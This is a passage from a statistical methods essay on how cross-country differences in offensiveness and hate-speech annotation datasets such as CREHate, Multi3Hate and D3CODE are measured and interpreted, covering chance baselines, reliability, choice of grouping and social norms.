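CREHate and Multi3Hate have yes/no labels, and their builders measured variation by how often two countries' majority labels match. To interpret such a figure, we need to know how often two panels of five would match if country made no difference. Lee and colleagues estimated this as follows:

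1. For each post, they took the 25 votes from all five countries and drew two groups of five at random.
2. They gave each group a majority label.
3. They calculated the share of the 1,580 posts on which the two labels matched.
4. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times to see how much this share varied by chance.

Bui and colleagues did the same for their 300 memes, with 30,000 repetitions.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
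|---|---|---|
| Agreement of random mixed groups | 81% | 79% |
| Standard deviation across repetitions | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Average agreement of two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Distance from mixed groups | 2.6 standard deviations below | 2.7 below |
| Widest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |
| Distance from mixed groups | 8.4 standard deviations below | 6.0 below |
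| Closest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
| Distance from mixed groups | 3.2 standard deviations above | Not significant |

Average agreement between two countries is about 2 percentage points lower than between mixed groups in CREHate, and 5 points lower in Multi3Hate. Both averages are about the same number of standard deviations below the mixed groups, because CREHate has five times as many posts, so its agreement figures vary less by chance. With ten times as many posts of the same kind, CREHate's average would be about eight standard deviations below the mixed groups, but the difference would still be about 2 points.

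The ranking of the two widest pairs depends on the measure. Singapore and South Africa are further from the mixed groups in standard deviations, but the United States and India are further in percentage points (12 against 7). Percentage points are the better measure of how much the countries disagree.

Lee and colleagues also report that all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. Four countries agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. These splits don't necessarily reflect cultural disagreement, because five panels from a single population would often split too. If mixed panels produced the two kinds of split in the same proportions, an average pairwise agreement of 81% would mean that five mixed panels were unanimous on about 61% of posts. Chance alone could therefore explain most of the splits between countries.

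### What the mixed groups leave out

The mixed groups are a useful benchmark, but they already include differences between countries. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another would call a certain post hateful. Two panels of five from the same country would agree 73% of the time, averaged over the two countries. Two panels from different countries would agree 34% of the time, and two panels drawn from the combined pool would agree 57% of the time. Agreement between countries is therefore 23 points lower than agreement between mixed panels, but 39 points lower than agreement within a country. The published comparisons, which use mixed groups, may therefore understate the effect of drawing panels from different countries.

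This also helps explain how Australia and Britain can agree more often than mixed groups, which include votes from Singapore and South Africa.

The best benchmark would be to have a second panel from each country rate the same posts. This is expensive, but a project could do it for a random sample of a few hundred posts.

The standard deviations in the table are also probably too small, because drawing votes separately for each post splits up each annotator's votes. One strict annotator in Singapore shifts about 77 posts in the same direction, so agreement between real panels varies more by chance than agreement between shuffled votes. An analyst can avoid this by randomly assigning annotators, with all their votes, to mock countries. The distance of 8.4 for Singapore and South Africa would probably remain large.

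The error is in the other direction for the average over all pairs of countries, because the standard deviation comes from single pairs of groups and an average of ten pairs varies less. The solution is to form five mock countries at once, average their ten pairs, and compare the real average with the mock average.

### Why a small share can still matter

If differences between countries account for 3% of the variation in ratings, knowing a person's country barely helps predict their rating. But a company choosing a filter's threshold, or a researcher describing a country, is interested in large groups. Averaging the ratings within each country mostly cancels out differences between individuals while preserving differences between countries.

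Squaring also makes variance shares look small. Suppose 30% of readers in one country and 40% in another would find a post offensive. With equal numbers from each, the average is 35%, the variance between the countries is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the between-country share is 1.1%. Yet if a million people in each country saw the post, it would offend 100,000 more in the second country than in the first.

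Wang and colleagues set out why averaging helps. If individual deviations are independent, their contribution to the variance of an average over *n* people falls in proportion to 1/*n*. We can use this to calculate how reliable a country mean is, meaning how much of the variation between measured country means reflects differences that a new sample from the same sources would reproduce. Using the D3CODE shares and ignoring the posts, the interaction and the residual,

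reliability = 2.9 / (2.9 + 39.5/*n*)

- With 5 annotators per country, 39.5/5 = 7.9, and 2.9/(2.9 + 7.9) = 0.27.
- With 100 annotators per country, 39.5/100 = 0.395, and 2.9/(2.9 + 0.395) = 0.88.

Reliability passes one half at 14 annotators. The omitted terms make little difference if everyone rates the same 35 posts, because most of the residual averages out across them. They matter much more for a mean based on a single post.

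Although the 2.9% share is small, a country mean based on several hundred people can still be reliable, as with D3CODE's samples from India, Nigeria and Canada. But it can be reliable without being accurate, because new samples from the same platform would repeat any recruitment bias. The 2.9% includes differences caused by such bias and by how people use the scale.

Wang and colleagues also tested the aggregation argument with language models. They asked nine models to predict whether each annotator would call a post offensive, with or without a profile of that person. Adding profiles and an instruction to reason about them barely changed the accuracy for individuals (58.8% against 58.7%, averaged over the two classes). But it reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.128 when the researchers averaged the predictions for each post and compared the result with the share of annotators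 who found it offensive. They conclude that averaging reveals a demographic signal that individual variation hides.

This result is weaker support than it seems, because a model can reduce its error just by varying its answers. A model given only the post will normally predict the same answer for every annotator, so its average is either 0 or 1. If 40% of annotators found the post offensive and the model predicts "no" for all of them, the squared error is 0.16. A model given different profiles can vary its predictions, and if it predicts "yes" for 30% of the annotators, the error is only 0.01, even if it picks the wrong 30%. Rerunning the models with invented profiles would show how much of the improvement comes from varied answers alone.

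### Strictness and disagreement about particular posts

A country effect, even a reliable one, measures only a difference in overall strictness, which could come from stricter norms about rudeness in general or merely from a habit of choosing higher numbers. The interaction between country and post shows which posts two populations disagree about. The average ratings below, from two countries, are invented and assume so many annotators that chance plays no part.

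| Post | Country A | Country B | Gap (A − B) | Interaction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a religion | 3.0 | 1.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Insult to a politician | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Swearing at a referee | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.6 | +0.4 | |

Country A is stricter by 0.4 points overall. For the joke about a religion, the average of both countries is 2.2, and A's country effect adds 0.2, so the model predicts 2.4 for A. The actual rating is 3.0, so the interaction is +0.6. Country A is more lenient about the insult to a politician. A report that gave only the two means would describe A as slightly more easily offended and miss that raters in the two countries object to different things.

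A general habit of choosing higher numbers can't easily explain why the gap between countries changes direction from one post to another. This makes the interaction between country and post a better place than the country effect to look for disagreements about norms on particular posts. But an interaction can also arise because unfamiliar slang, missing context and translation affect some posts more than others, or because the scale has limits. If both countries give the worst posts the maximum rating of 4, the stricter country can't rate them any higher, and the gap shrinks for reasons unrelated to norms.

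Common tests for yes/no labels can also miss the interaction. Lee and colleagues report that eight of their ten pairs of countries differed significantly on the McNemar test, which compares the number of posts that only one country labelled "hate" with the number that only the other did. The test therefore measures whether one country is stricter than the other. If each country labels as "hate" 100 posts that the other does not, the test shows no difference, although the countries disagree on 200 posts.

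The figures for the United States and India in Multi3Hate suggest that the interaction can be much larger than the difference in strictness. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that an Indian and an American panel would label a certain meme "hate". Averaged over the two countries, two panels from the same country then agree more often than one panel from each, by exactly

(*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

Indian annotators labelled 60% of the memes as hate speech and Americans 51%, so *q*₁ − *q*₂ averages about 0.09. If the difference were 0.09 for every meme, it would lower agreement by 0.09², or less than one percentage point. If it were confined to the most divisive third of the memes, it would be 0.27 for each of those and lower agreement by about 2.4 points. But agreement between the two countries was 12 points lower than between the mixed groups. Even with a margin of error of about five points, the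 Indian annotators' greater strictness can explain only a small part of this gap. Most of the disagreement beyond chance comes from differences that vary from meme to meme, whether because of norms, local knowledge or the Hindi captions.

Agreement in Multi3Hate also varies by subject. On average, two countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on 42% of the memes about transgender people. Norms might differ most on this subject. However, the dataset covers 15 topics, so if they are about equally represented, the 42% comes from around 20 memes and has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

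### How many annotators a single post needs

For each post that at least five people from a group have judged, Wang and colleagues calculate the interaction between post and group. They subtract the post's overall average from the group's average for that post, then subtract the group's usual deviation across all posts. They illustrate the pattern with a D3CODE comment on a historically sensitive topic. Annotators in Japan are generally less likely than others to call a comment offensive, but a Japanese annotator found this one offensive while most people did not. One person's answer is not evidence of a Japanese view, but it shows the kind of pattern to look for.

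They also found some evidence that such interactions are partly systematic. Language models that reasoned about an annotator's profile predicted the direction of the interaction better than chance, though by less than four percentage points. The test covered groups defined by age, gender and other traits as well as by country, so it is only indirect evidence about countries.

Five people per country are enough for a calculation like this over many posts, but not for a conclusion about a single post. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the gap between two countries' average ratings of one post, assuming that ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The last column shows the margins for the gap in yes/no votes on an evenly divided post.

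| Annotators per country | Gap on the 0-to-4 scale | Gap in the share voting "hate" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.5 points | ±62 percentage points |
| 20 | ±0.7 points | ±31 percentage points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±14 percentage points |
| 400 | ±0.2 points | ±7 percentage points |

With five annotators per country, only a very large gap between countries would be detectable on a single post, and D3CODE averages fewer than two per country for each comment. CREHate collected 39,500 votes, with five annotators per country on each of 1,580 posts. The same number of votes could have covered 79 posts with 100 annotators per country. That dataset would be poor for training a filter but much better for finding out what people in Singapore and South Africa disagree about.

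Small panels are enough to estimate the overall size of the interaction if there are many posts. Suppose two countries have five annotators each per post, and the gap between their averages has a variance of 0.70 across posts. With a standard deviation of 1.2 within each country, chance alone would produce a variance of 2 × 1.2²/5 = 0.58. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. The gap on a given post therefore typically differs from the overall gap by about a third of a point, but the data do not show which posts have larger or smaller gaps.

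A project can find the posts that countries rate most differently in two stages. It first collects five votes per country on every post, then picks the posts with the largest gaps between countries and has 100 new annotators per country rate them. The final estimate should use only the new ratings. Many posts will have been picked because chance exaggerated their gaps, and including the first votes would carry that exaggeration into the result.

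## Deciding whether nationality is the right grouping

With enough annotators from each group, a project can get a stable average rating for Singaporeans, and equally stable ones for Muslims, graduates or people who care strongly about protecting others. Which averages are worth reporting depends on how much the members of each group have in common and on what the averages are for. Cross-cultural psychologists have long debated whether nations are suitable groups, though mostly using surveys of values rather than ratings of offensive posts.

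### The dispute over nations

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's values depend on their country. They used data on almost 170,000 people from three sources: a survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Value Survey in 62 countries. People in different countries mostly agreed about which values matter most, and Fischer and Schwartz rejected strong claims that culture determines values.

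Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, report that nations account for 6 to 26% of the variance in Schwartz's data, depending on the type of value. If *s* is that share, two people from different countries typically differ 1/√(1 − *s*) times as much as two people from the same country. That is only 3% more at the bottom of the range and 16% more at the top.

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend grouping people by nation against this kind of evidence. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so the spread of individuals around a national average is no objection to treating nations as cultural units. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a common centre, and show that individual values in the World Values Survey cluster around such centres. When they averaged people's values within towns and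 sub-national regions, differences between nations accounted for most of the remaining variation.

Both sides can accept the same variance figures. Suppose that countries account for 10% of the variance in some value, towns within countries for 2%, and individuals within towns for 88%. Most of the variation is then between neighbours, as Fischer and Schwartz emphasise. But in an average over 50 people per town, the individual part shrinks to 88/50 = 1.8%, and the country share of the variance between town averages is

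10 / (10 + 2 + 1.8) = 73%

So the 10% measures how well nationality predicts a person's values, and the 73% measures how well it predicts the average values of a town. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, think researchers often miss the difference in aims between the tradition that studies how culture shapes individual minds and the one that compares societies.

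The 73% figure is weaker evidence for grouping by nationality than it seems, because averaging by town favours groupings that follow territory. Every town has men and women of different ages, so averaging removes most of the differences by sex and age. It preserves differences between countries because everyone in a town lives in the same country.

Akaliyski and colleagues have an answer to this, since they also report that ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups add a negligible amount to the variance that nations already explain. But a grouping can add little because it mostly explains the same variance as nation. Suppose nation alone explains 12% of the variance, religion alone 8%, and the two together 13%. Religion adds only one point because its other seven overlap with nation, and we can't tell from the data which of the two is responsible for those seven. Much of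 what looks like a national difference between Egypt and Britain, for example, might be religious.

The two sides also differ over how much agreement a culture needs. Fischer and Schwartz looked for values that people within a country share, and only conformity values looked like good candidates. Schwartz defines conformity as restraint from acts that might upset others or break social expectations. Judging what is offensive is closer to conformity than to ambition, so nationality may work better as a grouping for offensiveness than for most values. Differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in D3CODE, which is discouraging, but that dataset's comments have little to do with local life.

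Smith and Bond treat a national score as an approximate description of the setting people live in, and do not require people within a country to agree. They think the best argument for such scores is that they predict other facts about nations. A meta-analysis they cite found 87 significant country-level effects, with an average size of 0.46, for individualism–collectivism, a measure of how far a society puts the person or the group first. Builders of offensiveness datasets could apply the same test. If a country's average rating reflects something national, it should be related to independent measures, such as how often people there complain to broadcasters about offensive language.

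### Why projects keep recording nationality

Many decisions about online speech are made country by country, whatever psychologists conclude about culture. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. Courts and regulators order platforms to remove material within their own territory, and moderators who have to comply need to know how people there read a post. National news media also give people shared references, such as the events in Cologne behind the New Year meme.

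Country is also easy to record. Most annotators can easily name theirs, and recruitment platforms let researchers filter by it. Statistics offices publish the age, sex and education of each country's population, which a project needs to set quotas and weights. No census counts how many people score high on concern for others, so researchers could not check whether a sample of such people is typical.

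Some of these reasons support grouping people by residence rather than citizenship. An Indian engineer in Dubai is subject to Emirati law, so she belongs in the sample of a project that advises a platform operating there. A project on Emirati norms, however, would have to treat her separately.

None of this shows that people in a country share a standard. A German law can require a platform to remove certain posts in Germany even if Germans disagree about them.

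### Grouping people by their moral values

D3CODE's annotators completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on every moral concern, so they can be grouped directly by those scores instead of by nationality. The concerns include care, which is about physical and emotional harm to others, and purity, which is about bodily and spiritual contamination.

Davani and colleagues used the answers to group annotators with similar values into six clusters, then compared these clusters with the eight regions. An Egyptian may be in the same cluster as a Canadian and a different one from another Egyptian. The clusters are the better grouping if people in the same cluster agree about the comments more than people from the same region do.

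Some people, however, readily agree with any survey statement, and clustering on raw scores groups them together whatever their values. If they also choose high numbers when rating comments, their cluster will look stricter than the others because of how its members use rating scales. An analyst can reduce this problem by subtracting each person's average over all six concerns from their scores, so that the clusters reflect which concerns people put first.

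Davani and colleagues also tested whether moral values help to explain the gaps between regions. Their mediation analysis had three steps:

1. They confirmed that ratings differ by region.
2. They confirmed that regions differ on each of the six moral concerns.
3. They added each concern in turn to the model of region and ratings, and estimated how much of the regional effect passes through it.

Only Care and Purity had a significant mediating effect, and the estimates were small, at 0.034 and 0.007 rating points, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the two regions furthest apart. Without the Chinese data, the estimates rise to 0.043 and 0.015. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people answered the questionnaire straight after reading dozens of comments, many of them unpleasant. Someone upset by the comments might have expressed more concern about harm than they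 otherwise would have.

Davani and colleagues' conclusion that individual values matter more than geography rests partly on splitting each annotator's Care score into the country's average and the person's deviation from it. The coefficients in the published paper are:

| | Country average | Individual deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (*p* = .087) | 0.14 (*p* < .001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (*p* = .530) | 0.05 (*p* < .001) |

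A person whose Care score is one point above the national average gives ratings about 0.14 points higher than compatriots do. A country whose average is one point above another's gives ratings about 0.27 points higher, so the estimated effect of Care is larger between countries than within them. The country estimate is not statistically significant because it is based on only 21 countries, while the individual estimate uses 4,309 people. Its *p*-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so the true country effect could be zero, the same as the individual effect, or four times the individual effect.

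The country effect may be larger still. The paper describes the second coefficient as the effect of a person's deviation, but it lists the raw individual score, not the deviation, among the variables in the regression. If the raw score went in, the fitted equation can be rearranged as

0.14 × Care(person) + 0.27 × Care(country) = 0.14 × [Care(person) − Care(country)] + 0.41 × Care(country)

and the slope between countries is 0.41. On either reading, the results give no reason to think that the country average matters less than the individual score.

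This is a common problem in international surveys. *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* warns that data on many people in few countries allow reliable estimates of individual effects but make country effects hard to assess, which analysts often overlook. The problem also appears in D3CODE, where Davani and colleagues found that ratings fell by 0.96 points for each unit increase in an index of a country's cultural similarity to the United States, but the result was not significant (*p* = .18). When they removed China, the fall was 1.54 points and significant (*p* = .005). Because removing one of 21 countries changes the conclusion, the result is a weak basis for judging whether differences between countries matter more than differences between individuals.

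Davani and colleagues also cite the variance shares from their earlier analysis, in which individuals accounted for 39.5% and countries for 2.9%. But the 39.5% covers every lasting difference in how individuals rate, including differences due to patience, command of English and habits in using rating scales. To estimate how much of it comes from Care, suppose Care scores within a country have a standard deviation of one point, which is generous on a scale from 1 to 5 where most people score high. With a coefficient of 0.14, they would contribute 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to a total variance of about 1.8, or 1.1%, which is less than the countries' share. Errors in the questionnaire probably hide part of the effect, and a fuller set of values might explain more. Still, a person's Care score seems to be about as weak a predictor of their ratings as their country.

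Moral values are more useful for explaining a gap between countries than for replacing countries as the grouping. If two countries' samples differ in Care, and the gap in their offensiveness ratings shrinks once an analyst accounts for that difference, then Care helps explain the gap. But a platform can't set a filter for "people who score 4.5 on Care" because it can't identify them.

### Asking the people a post is about

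A post about Muslims affects Muslims differently from other readers, in any country. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) grouped the annotators of their dataset *ModelCitizens* by whether they belong to the group a post is about. The dataset contains about 40,000 toxicity judgments on 6,800 social media posts. They argue that merging all the judgments into one label hides what communities know about their own language.

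Members of the group can be stricter or more lenient than outsiders. They may recognise an old stereotype in an innocent-looking joke, or see a friendly in-joke where outsiders see abuse. A project therefore can't correct for missing members by shifting all its ratings in one direction.

Differences in who belongs to the targeted group can also create a country gap. About 77% of the South African annotators in CREHate were Black, compared with about 7% of the Americans. Suppose that in both countries 80% of Black people and 50% of others would call a certain anti-Black post hateful. The expected shares in the two samples are:

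- South Africa: 0.77 × 80% + 0.23 × 50% = 73%
- United States: 0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 50% = 52%

The gap between South Africa and the United States is 21 points, although Black readers in the two countries agree completely, as do the remaining readers. Part of such a gap is real in the sense that a much larger share of South Africa's readers are Black. But it would be wrong to attribute the gap to a South African attitude to jokes about race.

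Some groups live in too few countries for a comparison. A British project could recruit Irish Travellers to judge the pikey post, but a Singaporean one could hardly find any. Comparison works better for women, Muslims or gay people, who live everywhere, but asking people about their identity can be dangerous. Davani and colleagues limited their gender quotas to men and women because non-binary people cannot safely identify themselves in many countries, and questions about sexual orientation carry similar risks.

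Where possible, a project should record both annotators' country and their group membership, and report the two separately for posts about that group. If Muslims in Britain, India and Egypt rate a post about Muslims similarly while other annotators' ratings differ by country, the difference between countries comes from how non-Muslims see Muslims.

### Malays, Chinese and Indians in Singapore

In Singapore's 2020 census, about 74% of residents were Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian. Even a panel that reflects these shares gives Malays little influence on a majority label. Among randomly drawn panels of five, 48% have no Malay member, and only 2% have the three needed to decide the label.

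Suppose 80% of Malays and 35% of other Singaporeans would vote "hate" on a post like the one complaining that Malays act "holier than thou". Nationally, 41% would vote "hate". A random panel of five Singaporeans would label the post "hate" by majority vote about 34% of the time, compared with 94% for a panel of five Malays. The label "non-hate" would accurately reflect majority opinion in Singapore, but it would be a poor guide for a filter meant to protect Malay readers from abuse.

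Larger panels don't solve this, because with a hundred annotators per post the majority label would almost always be "non-hate", and the Malay view would be lost even more often than with a small panel. A project needs enough annotators from each group to report each group's answers separately, which means recruiting Malays and Indians at higher rates than their shares of the population. It can then weight the groups by their census shares to get a national figure.

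Recruiting Malays and Chinese separately also lets researchers test whether nation or ethnicity matters more, because both groups live across the border in Malaysia too. The percentages below are invented and show the share of each group that would call a post hateful.

| Annotators | Country matters more | Ethnicity matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese in Singapore | 40% | 40% |
| Malays in Singapore | 45% | 60% |
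| Chinese in Malaysia | 60% | 45% |
| Malays in Malaysia | 65% | 65% |

Akaliyski and colleagues' work points to the middle column. They plotted groups from inside five large countries and found that the groups formed distinct national clusters. If judgments of offensiveness follow the same pattern, Singaporean Malays should judge offensiveness more like Singaporean Chinese than like Malays in Malaysia.

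An ordinary comparison of the two countries could not distinguish between the columns. Suppose the Singaporean sample is 85% Chinese and the Malaysian sample is 30% Chinese, with Malays making up the rest of each. In the last column, the national figures are then 43% and 59%, a gap of 16 points. Within each ethnic group, however, the countries differ by only five points. The other 11 points come from the samples' different ethnic mixes.

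### Country and other demographics together

Lee and colleagues tested country, education, race and gender separately in CREHate, so their results cannot show which matters most. An analyst has to put all four into one model and see how much each adds once the others are included.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) studied values using the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten language models, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer to each question. They then scored how closely every respondent agreed with every model, and tried to predict these scores from the respondent's country and 15 other characteristics, such as education, income, occupation and religion.

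Country alone explained about as much of the variation as the 15 characteristics together, and using both explained substantially more than either alone. If countries differed only because some have more graduates or more religious people, adding country to the other characteristics would have made little difference. Wightman and colleagues also checked this by weighting respondents so that the countries had a similar mix of people. The characteristics they had recorded could not explain the differences between countries.

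This supports keeping nationality but also shows why nationality alone isn't enough. It seems to conflict with Akaliyski and colleagues' finding that other ways of grouping people add almost nothing to grouping them by nation. But the studies address different questions, because Wightman and colleagues predicted scores for individuals, while Akaliyski and colleagues' case depends on averages.

The scores are also an indirect measure of values. On a question with *R* possible answers, the score is

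1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / *R*

If a model chooses 3 on a five-point scale, respondents who choose 1 and 5 both score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, although their views are opposite. Country could therefore matter a lot for values but very little for these scores. Nobody in the study judged an offensive post, so the relative importance of country and demographics could also be different for offensiveness. Wightman and colleagues found that it varied even between sets of questions about values.

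A demographic trait may also have different effects in different countries. Wightman and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagree about this. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the effects of demographic traits on values vary significantly between countries, while Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture hardly changes the effects of age and gender. If Miles and Yeh's result holds for offensiveness, grouping all women together would mix women from countries where they are stricter than men with women from countries where they are not. Researchers can check for this by comparing the gap between men's and women's ratings in each country before combining countries.

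### From a group's average to one person's answer

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between groups also holds between individuals. Suppose three countries have average Care scores of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 and average offensiveness ratings of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Across countries, ratings rise by 0.4 points for each point of Care. But within each country, people with high and low Care scores might give the same ratings. It would then be wrong to predict from the country averages that a person with a high Care score will give higher ratings than someone in the same country with a low one.

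People commit the same fallacy when they treat a national average as a description of each citizen. A system trained on data in which Brazilians give higher average ratings than Australians could predict a high rating from every Brazilian user. It would often be wrong, since people within a country differ far more than the two averages do.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps predict individual answers. They started with a neural network that learns to predict each annotator's toxicity labels separately, then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group or education, among other traits, so that the network could learn group tendencies. The added layers did not significantly improve performance.

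Groups may still differ. The original network had already learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels. If an older man is strict, the network can learn this from his labels, so knowing that older men are often strict adds nothing. Group membership could be more useful for a new annotator whose labels the network hasn't seen.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) got a more favourable result in *When the Majority Is Wrong*. Their model used annotators' demographics and their opinions about online content to predict individual ratings, and did so 22% better than the baseline. However, they found that questions about people's experience online could largely replace the demographic questions. What people have seen online may affect their ratings more directly than their age or race does.

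Orlikowski and different colleagues returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using large language models and five labelling tasks. Training the models on annotators' demographics improved their predictions, but most of the improvement came from recognising particular annotators. An unusual combination of traits can identify one person almost as well as a name. The models learned little about how the traits relate to the labels. Wang and colleagues' small gain from adding profiles also fits this pattern.

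These results are evidence against using nationality to guess what a particular user will find offensive. They show little about whether two national averages differ, and most of the traits tested were not countries. A project can run the equivalent test on its own data by hiding one annotator's ratings at a time and predicting them from the average of the other annotators in the same country, age group or value cluster. Predicting hidden ratings guards against favoring a grouping just because it has more groups, since 21 countries will fit the existing data better than six clusters even if neither grouping is related to how people rate.

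### Testing whether a country has one shared standard

All these comparisons require the analyst to know which groups to try. Cultural consensus theory starts from the answers and tests whether they fit a single shared standard. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who interview people about a culture without knowing the right answers.

In the simplest version, every post has one answer that the culture regards as correct. Each annotator knows it with probability *d*, called competence, and otherwise guesses "hate" or "non-hate" with equal chance. If two annotators have competences *d*₁ and *d*₂, they give the same label with probability

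*m* = *d*₁*d*₂ + (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)/2

which rearranges to 2*m* − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂. Competence can therefore be worked out from agreement alone. Suppose that annotators A and B agree on 74% of posts, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. The products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so A's competence is √(0.48 × 0.40/0.30) = 0.8. B's is then 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and C's is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5.

The agreement rates among three annotators can nearly always be fitted this way. With more annotators, there are many more agreement rates than competences, and the rates will fit only if everyone is answering from the same standard. Analysts check this by using factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying patterns that reproduce the agreement rates. By the usual rule of thumb, a group has one culture if the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and nobody has a negative competence.

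This rule can miss a sizeable disagreement. Suppose a country has two equally large camps, all with the same competence, whose standards differ on a share *s* of the posts. Leaving chance aside, the first factor is then (1 − *s*)/*s* times as large as the second. If the camps differ on 40% of the posts, the ratio is 1.5 and the test detects them, but if they differ on 20%, the ratio is 4 and the country passes as one culture. A small minority is even easier to miss, so it helps to check who is on each side of the second factor even when a country passes. In Singapore, a second factor that separated Malays from Chinese would be a good reason to report the two groups separately.

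The test also needs posts that divide people, with roughly equal numbers of likely "hate" and "non-hate" answers. If most posts are plainly harmless, nearly everyone will agree on them, and any country will seem to have one culture.

Existing datasets are badly suited to measuring how often two annotators agree, because few of their annotators judged the same posts. Singaporeans in CREHate each labelled about 77 of the 1,580 posts. If the posts were assigned at random, two of them would share about four on average, which is too few to measure their agreement. Having 60 Singaporeans each label the same 100 posts would take 6,000 judgments, fewer than the 7,900 that Lee and colleagues collected per country.

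The same design can test nationality itself. An analyst combines the labels that 60 Singaporeans and 60 Britons gave to the same posts, then looks for a second factor without using the annotators' nationality. If the factor separates the two countries, nationality is a sensible grouping for those posts. If it separates graduates from other people, or Muslims from non-Muslims, in both countries, the project should group its annotators that way instead. A split between Britons and Singaporeans could still arise because some Singaporeans don't understand British slang, so the analyst should repeat the test on posts that both groups are known to understand.

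## Testing whether a remaining gap is a disagreement about norms

Even when researchers recruit comparable samples and make sure everyone understands a post, more Britons than Singaporeans may call it hateful. This remaining gap is a disagreement about norms only if people within each country share a standard for such posts and the two countries' standards differ. Ratings alone are weak evidence of this, because people can find a post offensive without believing that their compatriots would agree.

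### What makes a standard shared

On Cristina Bicchieri's influential account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule such as "don't joke about other people's religion" is a social norm in a group if enough people know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect most others to follow it, and they believe most others think they ought to. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations. Someone who would avoid such jokes even if nobody else cared has a moral conviction, which may or may not match a norm.

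An annotation question can therefore ask about at least four things.

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Does this post offend you? | Personal reaction |
| Is it wrong to post this? | Personal belief |
| How many people here post things like this? | Empirical expectation |
| Would most people here say it is wrong to post this? | Normative expectation |

The answers to the first and last questions can differ widely. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries are offended by jokes about clergy. In the first country, 80% believe that most of their compatriots would condemn anyone who posted one, and in the second only 30% believe this. Asking about personal offence would show no gap, although the jokes break a norm in the first country and not in the second. People in the first country are wrong about each other, which can easily happen when those who don't mind the jokes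 keep quiet. Two populations can also differ in how many people a post offends, while hardly anyone in either expects others to refrain from posting it.

D3CODE (Davani et al.) asked annotators whether they personally found a comment offensive, and noted that the answer might depend on context they could not see. CREHate (Lee et al.) told annotators to think like their compatriots, so its labels mix personal views with guesses about other people, and nobody can now tell which are which.

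Multi3Hate asked annotators to apply a definition of hate speech, adapted from the United Nations, that covers pejorative language about people on the basis of who they are. It also gave them examples and explained how the definition applied to each. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with a joke about Germans, but notices that it is pejorative, should label it hate speech. Differences between countries could therefore come from how people apply the definition.

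None of the three projects measured normative expectations separately, and agreement within a country is not a good substitute. Bui and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.39 and 0.47 in each country and interpret this as consensus within each culture. If half of all votes are "hate", an alpha of 0.4 means that two people from the same country disagree on 30% of the memes, compared with 50% by chance. People who disagree this often may not share a single standard.

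Researchers could measure norms directly with little extra work. After rating a post, annotators could guess how many out of 100 compatriots would say that nobody should post it, with a bonus for guesses close to the true figure. If the guesses cluster around 80 in one country and 20 in another, the two populations probably have different norms. If a country's guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100, people there have no common expectation to compare.

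### How people use the scale

Cross-national surveys often find that some populations choose the ends of a scale and others the middle, largely regardless of the question. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. In the invented example below, people in two countries react to a comment in the same way but give it different ratings.

| Reaction | Share in both countries | Rating in country A | Rating in country B |
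|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly offended | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| Mildly offended | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| Not offended | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The average rating is 1.4 in country A and 0.9 in country B, a gap of 0.5, which is larger than that between any two regions in D3CODE. If an analyst counts ratings of 2 or higher as "offensive", 50% of people in A and only 20% in B seem to find the comment offensive. The share of ratings above 0 is 50% in both countries, which correctly shows no difference here. This measure would fail if people in one country also chose 0 for mild offence.

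D3CODE's published averages don't show how much response styles matter. Ratings in the Arab region have a higher average and a wider spread than those in the Sinosphere. A tendency to choose the ends of the scale could widen the spread, but so could stricter norms, because most ratings are low and each additional high rating increases the spread.

An analyst could count how often each person chose the lowest or highest option in D3CODE's moral questionnaire, then check whether people from different regions who did so equally often still rate comments differently. The count is an imperfect measure of how people use a scale, since people with strong convictions also give extreme answers. The analyst could instead show people two posts and ask which is worse. This avoids the scale but measures only how people rank the posts, so two populations could rank them identically even if one tolerates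 far more.

### When a question works differently in two countries

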